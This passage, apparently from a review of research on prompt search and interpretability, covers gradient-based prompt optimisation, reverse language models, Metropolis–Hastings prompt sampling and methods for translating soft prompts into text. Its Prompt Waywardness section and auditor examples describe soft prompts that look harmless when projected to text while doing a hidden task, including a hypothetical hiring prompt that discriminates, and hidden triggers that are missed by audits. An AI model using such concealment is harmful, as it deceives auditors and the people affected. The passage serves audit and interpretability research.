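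A study of newer models makes the difference between fluency and meaning especially clear. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, looked for prompts that suppress unwanted traits. One of these was sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and proceeded in three steps:

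1. They averaged the model's internal activations over examples that show the trait, did the same for examples that don't, and took the difference as the direction of the trait. A second version built the direction from SAE latents.
2. They used EPO, with its fluency penalty, to find eight-token prompts that push the activations the opposite way.
3. They tried the prompts on new questions with two possible answers and counted how often the model preferred the unwanted one.

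Over three traits and three models, the two versions averaged 45.8% and 46.4% unwanted answers, compared with 55.5% for handwritten prompts. On sycophancy, the first version reduced Llama's rate from 72.5% to 49.9%. One prompt it found was `Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,`. This is a readable, grammatical fragment, but a reader can't tell from it why it would affect sycophancy. Many of the other prompts mixed languages, code and fragments of words. Saini and colleagues treat fluency only as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training text, and explicitly decline to equate it with readability.

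Some of the prompts also exploited the format of the test. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and the search found that putting a "b" in the prompt made the model more likely to answer "B". A model that chose answers at random would score 50%, the rate that counts as ideal for sycophancy. The fluency penalty doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because a stray letter adds little to the cross-entropy of a whole prompt.

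Garbled prompts can still be informative. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". Their strongest prompt for it was `following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,`. A far more fluent prompt, ending in "so for example", produced about 70% as much activation. A reader could tell from either prompt what the neuron responds to.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

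The best fluent prompt can't have a stronger effect than the best prompt overall, because fluent prompts are a subset of all possible prompts. But this doesn't determine the size of the gap in effect, which may be zero.

For evil twins, the best readable prompt is as good as the best prompt of any kind, because the original prompt is readable and a perfect match. A perfect search with a modest penalty should therefore find the original or something about as good, provided the string is long enough. The penalised search did worse than the plain one on most prompts, so the main weakness must be the search itself. When the target is a single short answer, the best readable prompt may be worse than the best garbled one, since garbled strings often beat the original question.

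Thompson and colleagues have further evidence that EPO misses good fluent prompts. They chose random directions in the activation space of Pythia-12B and looked for text that aligned the model's activations with them. With no limit on fluency, EPO beat the best human-written snippets from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the snippets were slightly better, although some of the snippets may also have had a cross-entropy above 6.

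Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a penalty on unnatural text could help the search by steering it away from gibberish dead ends. They added the penalty to GCG on 50 SAE latents, most of them difficult, with weights from 0.3 to 9. Higher weights led to lower activation across the whole set. This seems to contradict FluentPrompt, but the two studies had different goals. In FluentPrompt, Shi and colleagues needed prompts that would work on reviews the search hadn't seen, so a penalty may have kept the search from exploiting quirks of its training examples, whereas a prompt for a latent only has to activate that latent. Neither study tested this explanation.

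Cardoso and colleagues also asked three people, one of them an author, to rate prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches known examples). Adding a penalty with a weight of 1 did not significantly change the ratings. Their method, which searches better, scored significantly higher. Even for plain GCG, stronger activation correlated with higher ratings (0.65), and prompts that beat the strongest example in the dataset were nearly always interpretable. The raters saw an explanation of each latent next to the prompts, so the scores measure whether people recognise a pattern they already know about, which is easier than working it out. The better method also includes a penalty, mostly late in the run, but the result suggests that improving the search helps readers more than penalising unnatural text.

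Small models probably account for some of the poor results. Thompson and colleagues noticed that prompts became easier to understand when a larger model was used to score fluency, and Shi and colleagues suspect that they found no instructions because GPT-2 Large wasn't trained to follow them. But larger models alone don't solve the problem, at least at 4 to 8 billion parameters. Saini and colleagues used instruction-following models of that size, and searches that started from random tokens still produced fragments.

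The starting point made more difference. When Saini and colleagues began with a relevant English sentence, the results stayed much closer to English:

| Starting sentence | Unwanted answers | Result of the search | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully. | 71.2% | question. It is essential to correct misconceptions | 51.7% |
| I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation. | 72.3% | 000 I will provide an accurate and detailed | 54.2% |
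| Let's think critically and disagree if necessary. | 69.2% | think twice and ask if necessary. Yet | 56.3% |

The first result is readable and almost as effective as the best prompts from random starts. The starting sentence also tells the model to correct misconceptions and had hardly any effect, so that instruction doesn't explain the improvement of nearly 20 points, though a reader would naturally assume it does. The improvement must come from the stray "question.", the change from "important" to "essential", the missing "respectfully" or the missing full stop, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

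## Can language models steer the search back to readable text?

Saini and colleagues found that a search stays much closer to English when it starts from a relevant English sentence. A language model can write that sentence and suggest the edits that follow. GCG shortlists tokens that may lower the loss, whether or not they fit the surrounding text, while a language model mostly suggests words that fit.

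Researchers have used language models to steer the search toward readable text in two ways. Nando Tezoh and colleagues start with a question that a language model has written to suit the answer, then edit it with a sampling method. *ContextBench* keeps EPO's gradient search, which rewards both effect and fluency, and has a language model rewrite the text at regular intervals.

### Reverse language models

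An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A reverse language model predicts each token from the tokens after it, so it can start from an answer and write the question that leads up to it. This needs no new architecture, because developers can reverse the token order in the training texts and train as usual. To use the model, they feed it the reversed answer and then reverse its output.

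The probabilities multiply just as they do in the forward direction. For a text x with T tokens,

P(x) = P(x_T) × P(x_{T−1}|x_T) × … × P(x₁|x₂, …, x_T)

If the text is a question q followed by an answer a, the factors for the question's tokens multiply to P(q|a). This is the posterior from Bayes' rule, so it includes the prior P(q), which the usual search leaves out. A reverse model needs no fluency penalty because it has learned from human text which questions people tend to write.

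Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained such models with up to 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. Given a worked solution that multiplies three eggs a day by seven days, LEDOM wrote a sensible question about how many eggs Alyssa's cat eats in a week. It did worse on most standard tests than a forward model with the same architecture and training data. On trivia questions, for example, the 7-billion-parameter LEDOM scored 39%, compared with 57% for the forward model of the same size.

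In theory, both directions should be equally easy to learn, since the two products describe the same probability. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) found a small but very consistent difference in practice. LEDOM also had a higher training loss than its forward counterpart. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the structure of language, in which earlier words usually reveal more about a token than later words do.

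Researchers have used reverse models to find prompts since at least 2023. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, by Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, reported that a reverse model found natural-language prompts for specified outputs more effectively than gradient-based methods. An ordinary model can do a similar job if the user asks it for a question that would lead to a given answer, as *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) describes.

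In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the original prompt from a single reply. They had a Qwen3 chat model with 600 million parameters write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary. They reversed these passages, trained a new model of the same size on them, and fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with Qwen's replies. On 100 other prompts, the exact-match score was 65 out of 100. The score was 35 for the version of Qwen without chat training, and 17 when the replies came from a Llama 2 chat model.

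The score is probably a percentage of matching tokens. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because a measure that also counts partial matches was slightly lower, at 64. When Suhail and colleagues fed the reconstructed prompts to Qwen, its new replies matched the old ones about equally well, scoring 62.

A long reply contains many clues about its prompt, while a short answer contains few. Yin and colleagues express this with an identity from information theory:

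H(a|q) − H(q|a) = H(a) − H(q)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in nats. Suppose the questions in a collection have an entropy of 25 nats and their short answers 8 (both numbers are invented). Knowing only the answer then leaves 17 nats more uncertainty about the question than knowing only the question leaves about the answer. A name such as "Sebastian Vettel" answers many questions, so a reverse model has little basis for choosing the one a particular person asked.

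### The sampler

For their method, BayesPrompt, Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on NQ-Open, the quiz-style question-and-answer collection mentioned earlier. One copy learned to answer the questions. The other was trained on the same data with the tokens reversed, so that it could write a question for a given answer. That question is the first draft, or "warm start". It is usually fluent, but it may not make the answer very likely.

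The sampler then edits the draft with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose the type of edit at random: a replacement with probability 0.6, an insertion with probability 0.2 or a deletion with probability 0.2. A replacement can change one or two tokens.
2. Choose a position at random. For a replacement or an insertion, draw the new token from a language model. The forward model bases its suggestion on the words before that position, and the reverse model bases it on the words after it and the answer.
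3. Compute the probability of accepting the edited question q′ in place of the current question q.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the acceptance probability, keep q′. Otherwise, keep q.

After a set number of steps, the question that remains is the result. The acceptance probability is

α = min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q|q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′|q)])

P(a, q) is the likelihood multiplied by the prior, P(a|q) × P(q). Q(q′|q) is the probability that the sampler proposes q′ from q, and Q(q|q′) is the probability of the reverse proposal.

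Here is an example of one decision, with invented numbers. The answer is "Lisbon", every word is one token, and the forward model has proposed replacing "main" with "oldest".

| | Current question | Proposed question |
|---|---|---|
| Text | what is the main city of portugal | what is the oldest city of portugal |
| Probability of "Lisbon" after the question | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the question as text | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
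| Product of the two | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Probability of drawing this word after "what is the" | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The proposed question makes "Lisbon" a third as likely but is three times as probable as text, so the products are equal. However, the sampler is twice as likely to propose "oldest" in this position as "main", so without a correction it would end up at "oldest" too often. The ratio of the Q terms, 0.002/0.004 = 0.5, corrects for this. (The chance of choosing this position is one in seven in both directions, so it cancels.) The acceptance probability is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the random number is 0.37, the sampler moves to "oldest", and if it is 0.62, it stays at "main".

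For replacements that the forward model proposes, the formula has a simpler form. P(q′) contains the probability of the new word after the words before it, and Q(q′|q) contains the same number, so the two cancel. The same happens with the old word. This leaves

α = min(1, [P(a|q′) / P(a|q)] × [P(later words|q′) / P(later words|q)])

where the second ratio compares how well the words after the edit follow from the words up to and including it. In the example, "city of portugal" must be 1.5 times as probable after "what is the oldest" as after "what is the main", and a third of 1.5 is again 0.5. The new word already fits what comes before it, so the rule only has to check that it also fits the rest of the question and the answer.

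The sampler avoids some of GCG's difficulties. It can change two tokens at once, so it can get from "New York" to "Los Angeles" without passing through "Los York". It can make the question longer or shorter. It sometimes accepts a worse question, so it can escape dead ends. It needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

In the long run, a Metropolis–Hastings chain visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability. The method can therefore produce many different questions for one answer, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues consider an important advantage over methods that look for a single best prompt. In their tests, though, they kept only the last question from each chain.

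The guarantee holds only for an unlimited number of steps, and the chains moved slowly, accepting about 2% of the proposals. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains started in a region of high probability, where few changes are improvements. It could also mean that the proposals were poor. A word that fits the text to its left often clashes with the text to its right, as in "what is the name city of portugal", and the reverse model has the opposite problem.

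They also report that chains using forward proposals and chains using reverse proposals reached about the same average probability, and conclude that the sampler explores well. But all these chains started from questions from the reverse model, so their averages could be similar even if the chains hadn't moved far. Starting some of them from random tokens would have been a harder test.

### Results on 371 questions

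Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the sampler on the 371 answers that they had used for GCG and PEZ. Each cell below compares the resulting prompts with the questions that people originally wrote:

| Method | Starting point | Probability of the answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random tokens | Much higher | Much lower |
| GCG | Reverse model's question | Much higher | Better than from random tokens, still much lower |
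| GCG with the prior | Random tokens | About the same | Much lower |
| GCG with the prior | Reverse model's question | Noticeably lower | Somewhat lower |
| PEZ | Random tokens | About the same | Much lower |
| PEZ | Reverse model's question | About the same | Better than from random tokens, still much lower |
| Sampler | Reverse model's question | Slightly lower | Closest to the original |

The warm start made all three older methods more fluent, but only GCG with the prior came close to the sampler. GCG with the prior produced, for example, "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?", which is clumsy but understandable. Plain GCG also started from a fluent question but turned it into gibberish. A good start and a prior therefore work much better together than either does alone.

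The sampler did only slightly better than GCG when GCG had both advantages, so most of the improvement over the usual search doesn't depend on Metropolis–Hastings. Some of it may not depend on editing either, but Nando Tezoh and colleagues don't separately report how fluent or effective the reverse model's questions were before any search changed them, so it's hard to tell how much the sampler added.

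A language model also compared the four methods' prompts for each answer and picked the one most likely to draw that answer from a knowledgeable assistant. The sampler won 329 times, compared with 23 for PEZ, 13 for plain GCG and 6 for GCG with the prior. A second test scored grammar from 0 to 1. The sampler's questions mostly scored between 0.9 and 1, while the other methods' scores were widely spread, with a peak between 0.4 and 0.5.

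These margins exaggerate the sampler's advantage, because it started from the reverse model's questions while the other three started from random tokens. The comparison also left out the strongest competitor, GCG with both the prior and the warm start. The judge's instructions named the methods, so its ratings may not have been blind to which method produced each prompt, and no people rated the prompts.

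### Readable questions with the wrong meaning

Many of the sampler's questions are readable but ask about something else. The last column in this table appears to be the answer that the model gave to the sampler's question:

| Original question | Expected answer | Sampler's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| who won the 2018 formula 1 french grand pix tournament | Sebastian Vettel | who the most professional racing driver is in the current century | Sebastian Vettel |
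| what were the 2 sides in ww1 called | the Triple Entente; Allied Powers | was the and fought in ww1 together too? | France |
| when did the petrified forest became a national park | 1962 | when did the first superamas song come out | 1987 |

For the game between Baylor and Vanderbilt, GCG had found the string with "relocated". The sampler produced a muddled question about where in a park a "center of gravity crowd" will take place. The model then named a grassy area in the middle of the park instead of answering "Houston, Texas" as before.

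The paper prints 13 of the sampler's questions, and only two of them drew the expected answer. GCG's strings from random starts did about as badly on the same examples. A prompt can fail even when it makes the expected answer much more likely, because another answer can still be likelier. For four of the 13 answers, Nando Tezoh and colleagues also print results from warm starts. Plain GCG drew the expected answer in all four cases, GCG with the prior did so in two, and the sampler also did so in two. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that a fluent question can fail to draw the expected answer.

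The prior can cause this kind of drift, because a general question is usually more probable as text than a specific one, and that difference can outweigh the answer. Even a perfect search might therefore return a vague question about the best racing driver instead of a precise one about the 2018 French Grand Prix.

This may satisfy someone who wants any readable question that leads to "Sebastian Vettel", but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the original prompt was about. A larger model would probably write better questions and know more of the answers, but it couldn't recover details that a short answer doesn't contain. Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested only the 1-billion-parameter model to save computation, though they say the method should work unchanged on larger ones.

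### Two helpers for EPO

*ContextBench* uses language models less often. It runs EPO for 150 steps on eight 36-token prompts, starting from random web text, and a helper model intervenes occasionally. The targets are mostly SAE latents.

The first variant, EPO-Assist, uses GPT-4o as the helper. Every 50 steps, GPT-4o receives the current prompts, ranked by how strongly they activate the latent, and writes new ones. Its instructions are to write grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, at least one close imitation of the top one, and some prompts that explore different guesses about what activates the latent. EPO cuts or pads the new prompts to 36 tokens, swaps them into its set, and continues. GPT-4o doesn't receive a description of the latent, so it must infer the pattern from EPO's half-readable examples.

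The second variant, EPO-Inpainting, relies on the fact that a latent has a separate activation at every token. Every 15 steps, it does the following:

1. It freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, which is nine out of 36.
2. It freezes each of the other 27 with a probability of 25%, or about seven more.
3. It has another model fill in the remaining 20 or so tokens.

For a latent that responds to "for example", this would keep the word "example" and replace much of the junk around it. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fills the gaps. Such a model learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens, and it can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas BayesPrompt's proposals use the context on only one side at a time.

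The helper models add little running time. On one graphics card, a step of EPO took about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds. Averaged over all steps, the calls add roughly 3% to the running time for LLaDA and 13% for GPT-4o.

LLaDA may not be ideal for this, though. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, placed 128 masked tokens in front of school arithmetic problems and asked the same public version of LLaDA to fill them in, using solved problems as a guide. In the example they print, it filled the gap with end-of-text markers. They attribute this to its chat training, which masks tokens in replies but never in prompts. EPO-Inpainting leaves real tokens scattered around the gaps, so this failure may be less common there.

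Fujinuma and Sakaguchi retrained LLaDA with gaps in both prompts and replies, which made it much better at filling in prompts. When they used these prompts to have the model grade summaries, the correlation between its grades and people's grades rose from 0.09 with the public version to 0.49, and to 0.54 after a further round of training.

One of the filled-in prompts is readable but odd. The original described five grades in words, from "Very poor overall" to "Excellent overall". LLaDA replaced the descriptions with the numbers 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 4.8 and 5.0. This version worked slightly better than the original, though a human grader would find it less helpful. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi think the numbers made the model more likely to give decimal grades, which agreed more closely with human judgement.

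### Results on internal features

*ContextBench*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, contains 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The published results cover only the 102 from Gemma. The team chose latents that differ in how often they are active, in the variety of words that activate them, and in whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages.

A method wins on a latent if its best prompt reaches a higher peak activation than the other method's best prompt. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats count.

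| Comparison | Wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO | 60% | 50.5–69.6% |
| EPO-Assist against EPO | 57% | 47.4–66.3% |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist | 56% | 46.0–65.7% |
| EPO against GPT-4o alone | 97% | 93.2–100% |

EPO-Inpainting's advantage over plain EPO is small and barely significant, and EPO-Assist's could be due to chance. The advantage also depends on the target. When the researchers targeted the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the peak, EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on only 53.5% of latents, and EPO-Assist did on 48.5%. GCG, which has no fluency penalty, beat all three.

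Gradient search has a much clearer advantage over a language model working alone. When GPT-4o worked alone, it received more information than it did as a helper, including a description of each latent and the dataset texts that activate it most. EPO's prompts still averaged 3.1 times the activation of the strongest dataset text, compared with 0.45 times for GPT-4o's. The description was sometimes misleading. One latent responded mainly to the number "1", which the gradient-based methods found and GPT-4o did not.

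The limits on cross-entropy put GPT-4o at some disadvantage. Only 261 of its 612 texts were within the range, and the rest were probably too predictable, because GPT-4o writes very fluently. The limits also excluded its strongest text, which had an activation over 30 times that of the best dataset example. But counting every text raises its average only to 0.68, so the limits can't explain most of the difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

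These win rates measure activation, so they don't show whether the helpers made prompts more readable. The researchers report that both variants also improved fluency, but about 86% of each variant's prompts fell within the accepted range, compared with 90% for plain EPO. The lower share doesn't refute the reported improvement, since a prompt can also miss the range by being too predictable.

The correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and human fluency ratings comes from five people who rated 80 sentences, 20 each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The raters agreed closely with one another. The result supports using cross-entropy to compare methods whose output ranges from gibberish to polished English.

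### Story tasks and the second meaning of "rash"

In the benchmark's story tasks, a method rewrites one sentence in the middle of a short story to make a chosen word more likely than the model's usual continuation. The score is the change in the difference between the two words' logits, which are the model's outputs before softmax. In one story, a hiker reaches a summit, the usual continuation is "triumphant", and the chosen word is "injured". EPO produced the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is fluent and works for an obvious reason.

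Working alone and without gradients, GPT-4o produced a larger change than EPO on 87.5% of stories and a larger change than EPO-Assist on 83%. It was given the target word, while the GPT-4o in EPO-Assist had to guess the word from EPO's candidates. EPO-Assist still beat EPO on 69% of stories. This comparison left out EPO-Inpainting because the story target has no separate score for each token.

Whether a search is necessary therefore depends on the kind of target. A capable language model can already name events that lead to an injury on a mountain. When the target is a particular direction inside Gemma, the gradient supplies information about what activates it that the model can't get from its understanding of language.

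The choice of helper model also affects the balance between effect and fluency. With GPT-4o, EPO-Assist's sentences had an average cross-entropy of 8.46, close to the upper limit and equivalent to a perplexity of about 4,700. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the average was 5.38, but the effect was about a fifth weaker. GPT-4o stayed closer to EPO's candidates, as instructed, while GPT-4o-mini mainly edited the language for fluency. Because the benchmark counts only sentences within the limits, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

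A helper can also make crude shortcuts less common. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO-Assist inserted the chosen word directly in two, while plain EPO did so in eight. Other shortcuts are harder to filter out. For example, in a story about a house with new locks and an alarm, EPO changed the expected word from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" to the end of the sentence.

In the healthcare story described earlier, EPO found a shortcut that relies on the two meanings of "rash". The original sentence said the politician had worked with policy researchers and studied similar systems abroad. A writer who wanted experts to call the plan "rash" would probably have made the politician careless or hasty. EPO instead produced the nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which points to the skin condition.

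Better grammar wouldn't have removed this shortcut. A helper could have turned the words into "He had spent the week in bed with shingles and a fever", which is readable and might have the same effect, but it still wouldn't show what makes the model consider a policy hasty. Double meanings like this were rare (one among EPO's 20 sampled stories and none among EPO-Assist's), but neither the fluency penalty nor the limits on cross-entropy can detect them.

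## Can a finished prompt be translated into natural language?

A translator starts after the search is over, with a prompt that already works, and has to produce readable text with the same effect. A language model that helps during the search, by contrast, can correct its rewrites later, because the search continues after each one. Most research on translation deals with soft prompts, which are vectors that people can't read. Some methods work from the vectors, and others from the outputs or internal activations they produce.

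### Nearest-token projection

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the closest real token, a method called nearest-token projection. One measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, with "good" at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, 1). The vector (3.0, 2.9) has a dot product of 3.0 with "good" and 2.9 with "film", so it becomes "good". The vectors (0.2, 0) and (50, −40) also become "good". A reader sees the same word each time, even though the model receives three very different inputs.

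Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading such a reading can be. They chose a text that had nothing to do with a task, then trained a soft prompt to do the task well while staying close to the text:

loss = task loss + γ × (squared distance from the text's embeddings) / (number of tokens)

The weight γ was 0.01, and training started from the text's own embeddings. They used 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. The model was GPT-2 Large. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the distance term. The last column shows how closely the nearest tokens matched the irrelevant text, with 100% for a perfect match:

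| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, close to an irrelevant text | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Question types | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One of these prompts sorted news by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an unrestricted prompt, but its nearest tokens were a line of computer code. Where the match wasn't perfect, the wrong word sometimes hinted at the prompt's actual task. In a sentence about "passive sheep", for example, "passive" became "terrible", which is one of the five labels for film reviews.

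When Khashabi and colleagues used true descriptions of the tasks instead of irrelevant texts, the prompts lost the same share of their accuracy, about 1.5%. The loss was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Only very short texts of about four tokens were hard to match.

From these results, Khashabi and colleagues hypothesize that, for any task and any text, some soft prompt does the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt and still projects to the text. They call this prompt waywardness. The experiments support it for five tasks and one family of models. They also prove that, for almost every method of projection, infinitely many soft prompts project to any given text, but the proof doesn't show that any of these prompts can do a particular task. For that, they only argue that a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so even the small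 region around one text may contain prompts for many tasks.

The training deliberately pushed these prompts towards the chosen texts. Ordinary soft prompts usually project to gibberish. Patel and colleagues suggest this may be because token embeddings are so far apart that a trained vector is rarely near any of them. The experiment shows that even a fluent projection wouldn't be trustworthy. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that ranks job applicants with a soft prompt. It could show its customers a harmless projection while the prompt discriminates against a minority.

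### Guessing the instruction from the outputs

A translator can also ignore the prompt's text and look only at the outputs it produces. GPT-4 worked this way in the evil-twins study, but it never tested its guesses. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that does test them. It was designed to explain datasets, so given pairs such as "2 5" and "7", or "3 1" and "4", it should find an instruction like "Add the inputs". To translate a trigger this way, one would first have to run it on many inputs and collect the outputs, which Singh and colleagues didn't do.

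The method needs no gradients:

1. Show a language model some of the pairs and have it complete a phrase such as "To compute the output from the input," several times.
2. Use each completion as a prompt and compute how probable it makes the correct outputs.
3. Keep the best few, cut each one off at a random point, and have the model write new endings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops improving.

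The search might keep "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order" after the first round. It could then cut them to "Combine the" and "Sum" and expand these into "Combine both arguments" and "Sum the numbers". The candidates remain fluent because a language model writes all of them.

Singh and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often the top-ranked prompt contained a suitable keyword, such as "add" or "sum":

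| Collection of tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Guessing without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks from Allen NLI | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Language tasks from Instruction Induction | 28% | 8% | 1% |

Checking for a keyword is a lenient test, but comparing the first and last columns shows how much a translator improves by testing and revising its guesses.

iPrompt's arithmetic prompts also transferred well. On GPT-J they reached 51.5% accuracy, ten points above AutoPrompt's strings. On GPT-3 they reached 62.1%, compared with 40.8% for AutoPrompt's strings and 76.0% for the correct instruction. This is evidence that readable prompts transfer better, but iPrompt's prompts also described the task more often, which may matter more than readability.

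The method works only if the correct description gets the best score. Singh and colleagues checked this on four arithmetic tasks by trying different words in "Return the ___ of the inputs". GPT-J and GPT-3 were accurate only with the correct word, while smaller models failed with every word. The method therefore can't identify a task's description using a model that can't do the task.

For an auditor, the main weakness of this approach is that the translation covers only behaviour that appears in the samples. Suppose a trigger makes a model recommend one brand whenever a user asks about shoes. If none of the sampled inputs mentions shoes, the translation will leave out this behaviour. The outputs also don't show which part of the trigger caused them.

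### Patching the activations into a second prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, look inside the model instead. Their method, InSPEcT, copies the activations that a soft prompt produces into a second run of the same model. Researchers call this patching. For a soft prompt of n vectors, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its n activation vectors at one layer, the source layer.
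2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with n placeholders, each of them an "x".
3. Run the model on this second prompt. At another layer, the target layer, overwrite the placeholders' activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model treats the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task. For a 14-vector prompt trained on film reviews, LLaMA2-7B-Chat generated "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The listed tasks mainly set the format. Even when the second prompt contained only the placeholders, the model's response to a prompt for sorting news began "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!", which includes all four correct labels.

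The best descriptions named every label, but others were unclear or empty, especially early in a soft prompt's training. Descriptions were generally better for soft prompts that were longer or did their task more accurately.

InSPEcT's output depends heavily on the choice of layers. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of source and target layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most pairs produce nonsense. They chose the best pair by comparing the output with the known description of the task. An auditor who doesn't know what a prompt does can't make this comparison, and would have to use a pair that worked on other prompts.

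Ramati and colleagues also tried to find out how a soft prompt does its task. They trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI has accidental shortcuts because some words are more common with one answer than with the others. "Outside", for example, often appears when the answer is "follows". This time, the researchers used the second prompt to ask which features the model uses to choose each label.

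They then measured whether the soft prompts used the shortcuts. For example, if 65% of the examples with "outside" are true cases of "follows" and the model answers "follows" for 70% of the examples with "outside", the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained a shortcut word and averaged about zero when it didn't. This is good evidence that activations can reveal more than the name of a task. But the test combined prompts from different stages of training, so shortcut words and biased answers could both have become more common during training without being otherwise connected.

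A correct description isn't always a good replacement for the prompt. Ramati and colleagues print three cases in which they used InSPEcT's text as a prompt:

| Task | Text from InSPEcT | Accuracy with the soft prompt | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment | 95% | 8.4% |
| Film reviews | Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral | 90% | 75% |
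| Subjective or objective | a definition of "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

Random guessing among four news topics would score 25%. A reader can tell from the list of topics what the soft prompt is for, but the list doesn't include an instruction to answer with one of them. Ramati and colleagues don't intend their descriptions to replace soft prompts, but if a translation has to keep a prompt's effect, the missing instruction is a serious shortcoming.

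### A trained translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill trained a model specifically to translate soft prompts. The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct translation of a soft prompt, so there are no examples to learn from. They got around this by training soft prompts for tasks they could describe and using the description as the translation. For classification tasks, they did the following:

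1. A language model wrote five related labels, such as "music", "films", "books", "art" and "software", with random words as inspiration.
2. It wrote 100 sentences for each label.
3. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors that makes Llama 3.1 8B assign the correct labels to these sentences.
4. They paired the soft prompt with the list of labels.

They repeated this for 5,500 datasets. Then they fine-tuned a copy of Llama on 90% of the pairs to write each label from its vector, and tested it on the rest.

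The translator found four out of five correct labels on average, a recall of 0.80, but it also tends to add wrong ones. For a prompt that sorts text into "drum", "piano", "violin", "flute" and "guitar", it listed all five plus "harp", "cello" and "banjo". Recall in this example is 5/5 = 1, and precision, the share of listed labels that are correct, is 5/8 = 0.63. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 1 × 0.63 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.77. The translator's average F1 score was 0.68.

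InSPEcT scored zero on both measures when it used a single pair of layers for all tasks, chosen on a small part of the training data. Kongsomjit and colleagues also searched for the best pair for each of five well-known datasets. With those pairs, InSPEcT found all the labels for three datasets, 60% for the fourth and 16% for the fifth. The translator found all the labels for four and 83% for the fifth. The translator is clearly better, but the zero scores make the difference look larger than it is.

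The translator also worked on soft prompts that did their task badly. One prompt, meant to distinguish "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", was only 41% accurate, but the translator listed all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode the correct task and the model isn't capable enough to carry it out. A translation may therefore describe what a prompt was trained to do rather than what it does.

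### What "32% of the performance" means

A second translator learned from a wider range of tasks, such as summarising texts and writing questions. It used 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing, and each task's written instructions served as the correct translation. The researchers then gave Llama the translations as prompts and scored its answers with ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the correct answer.

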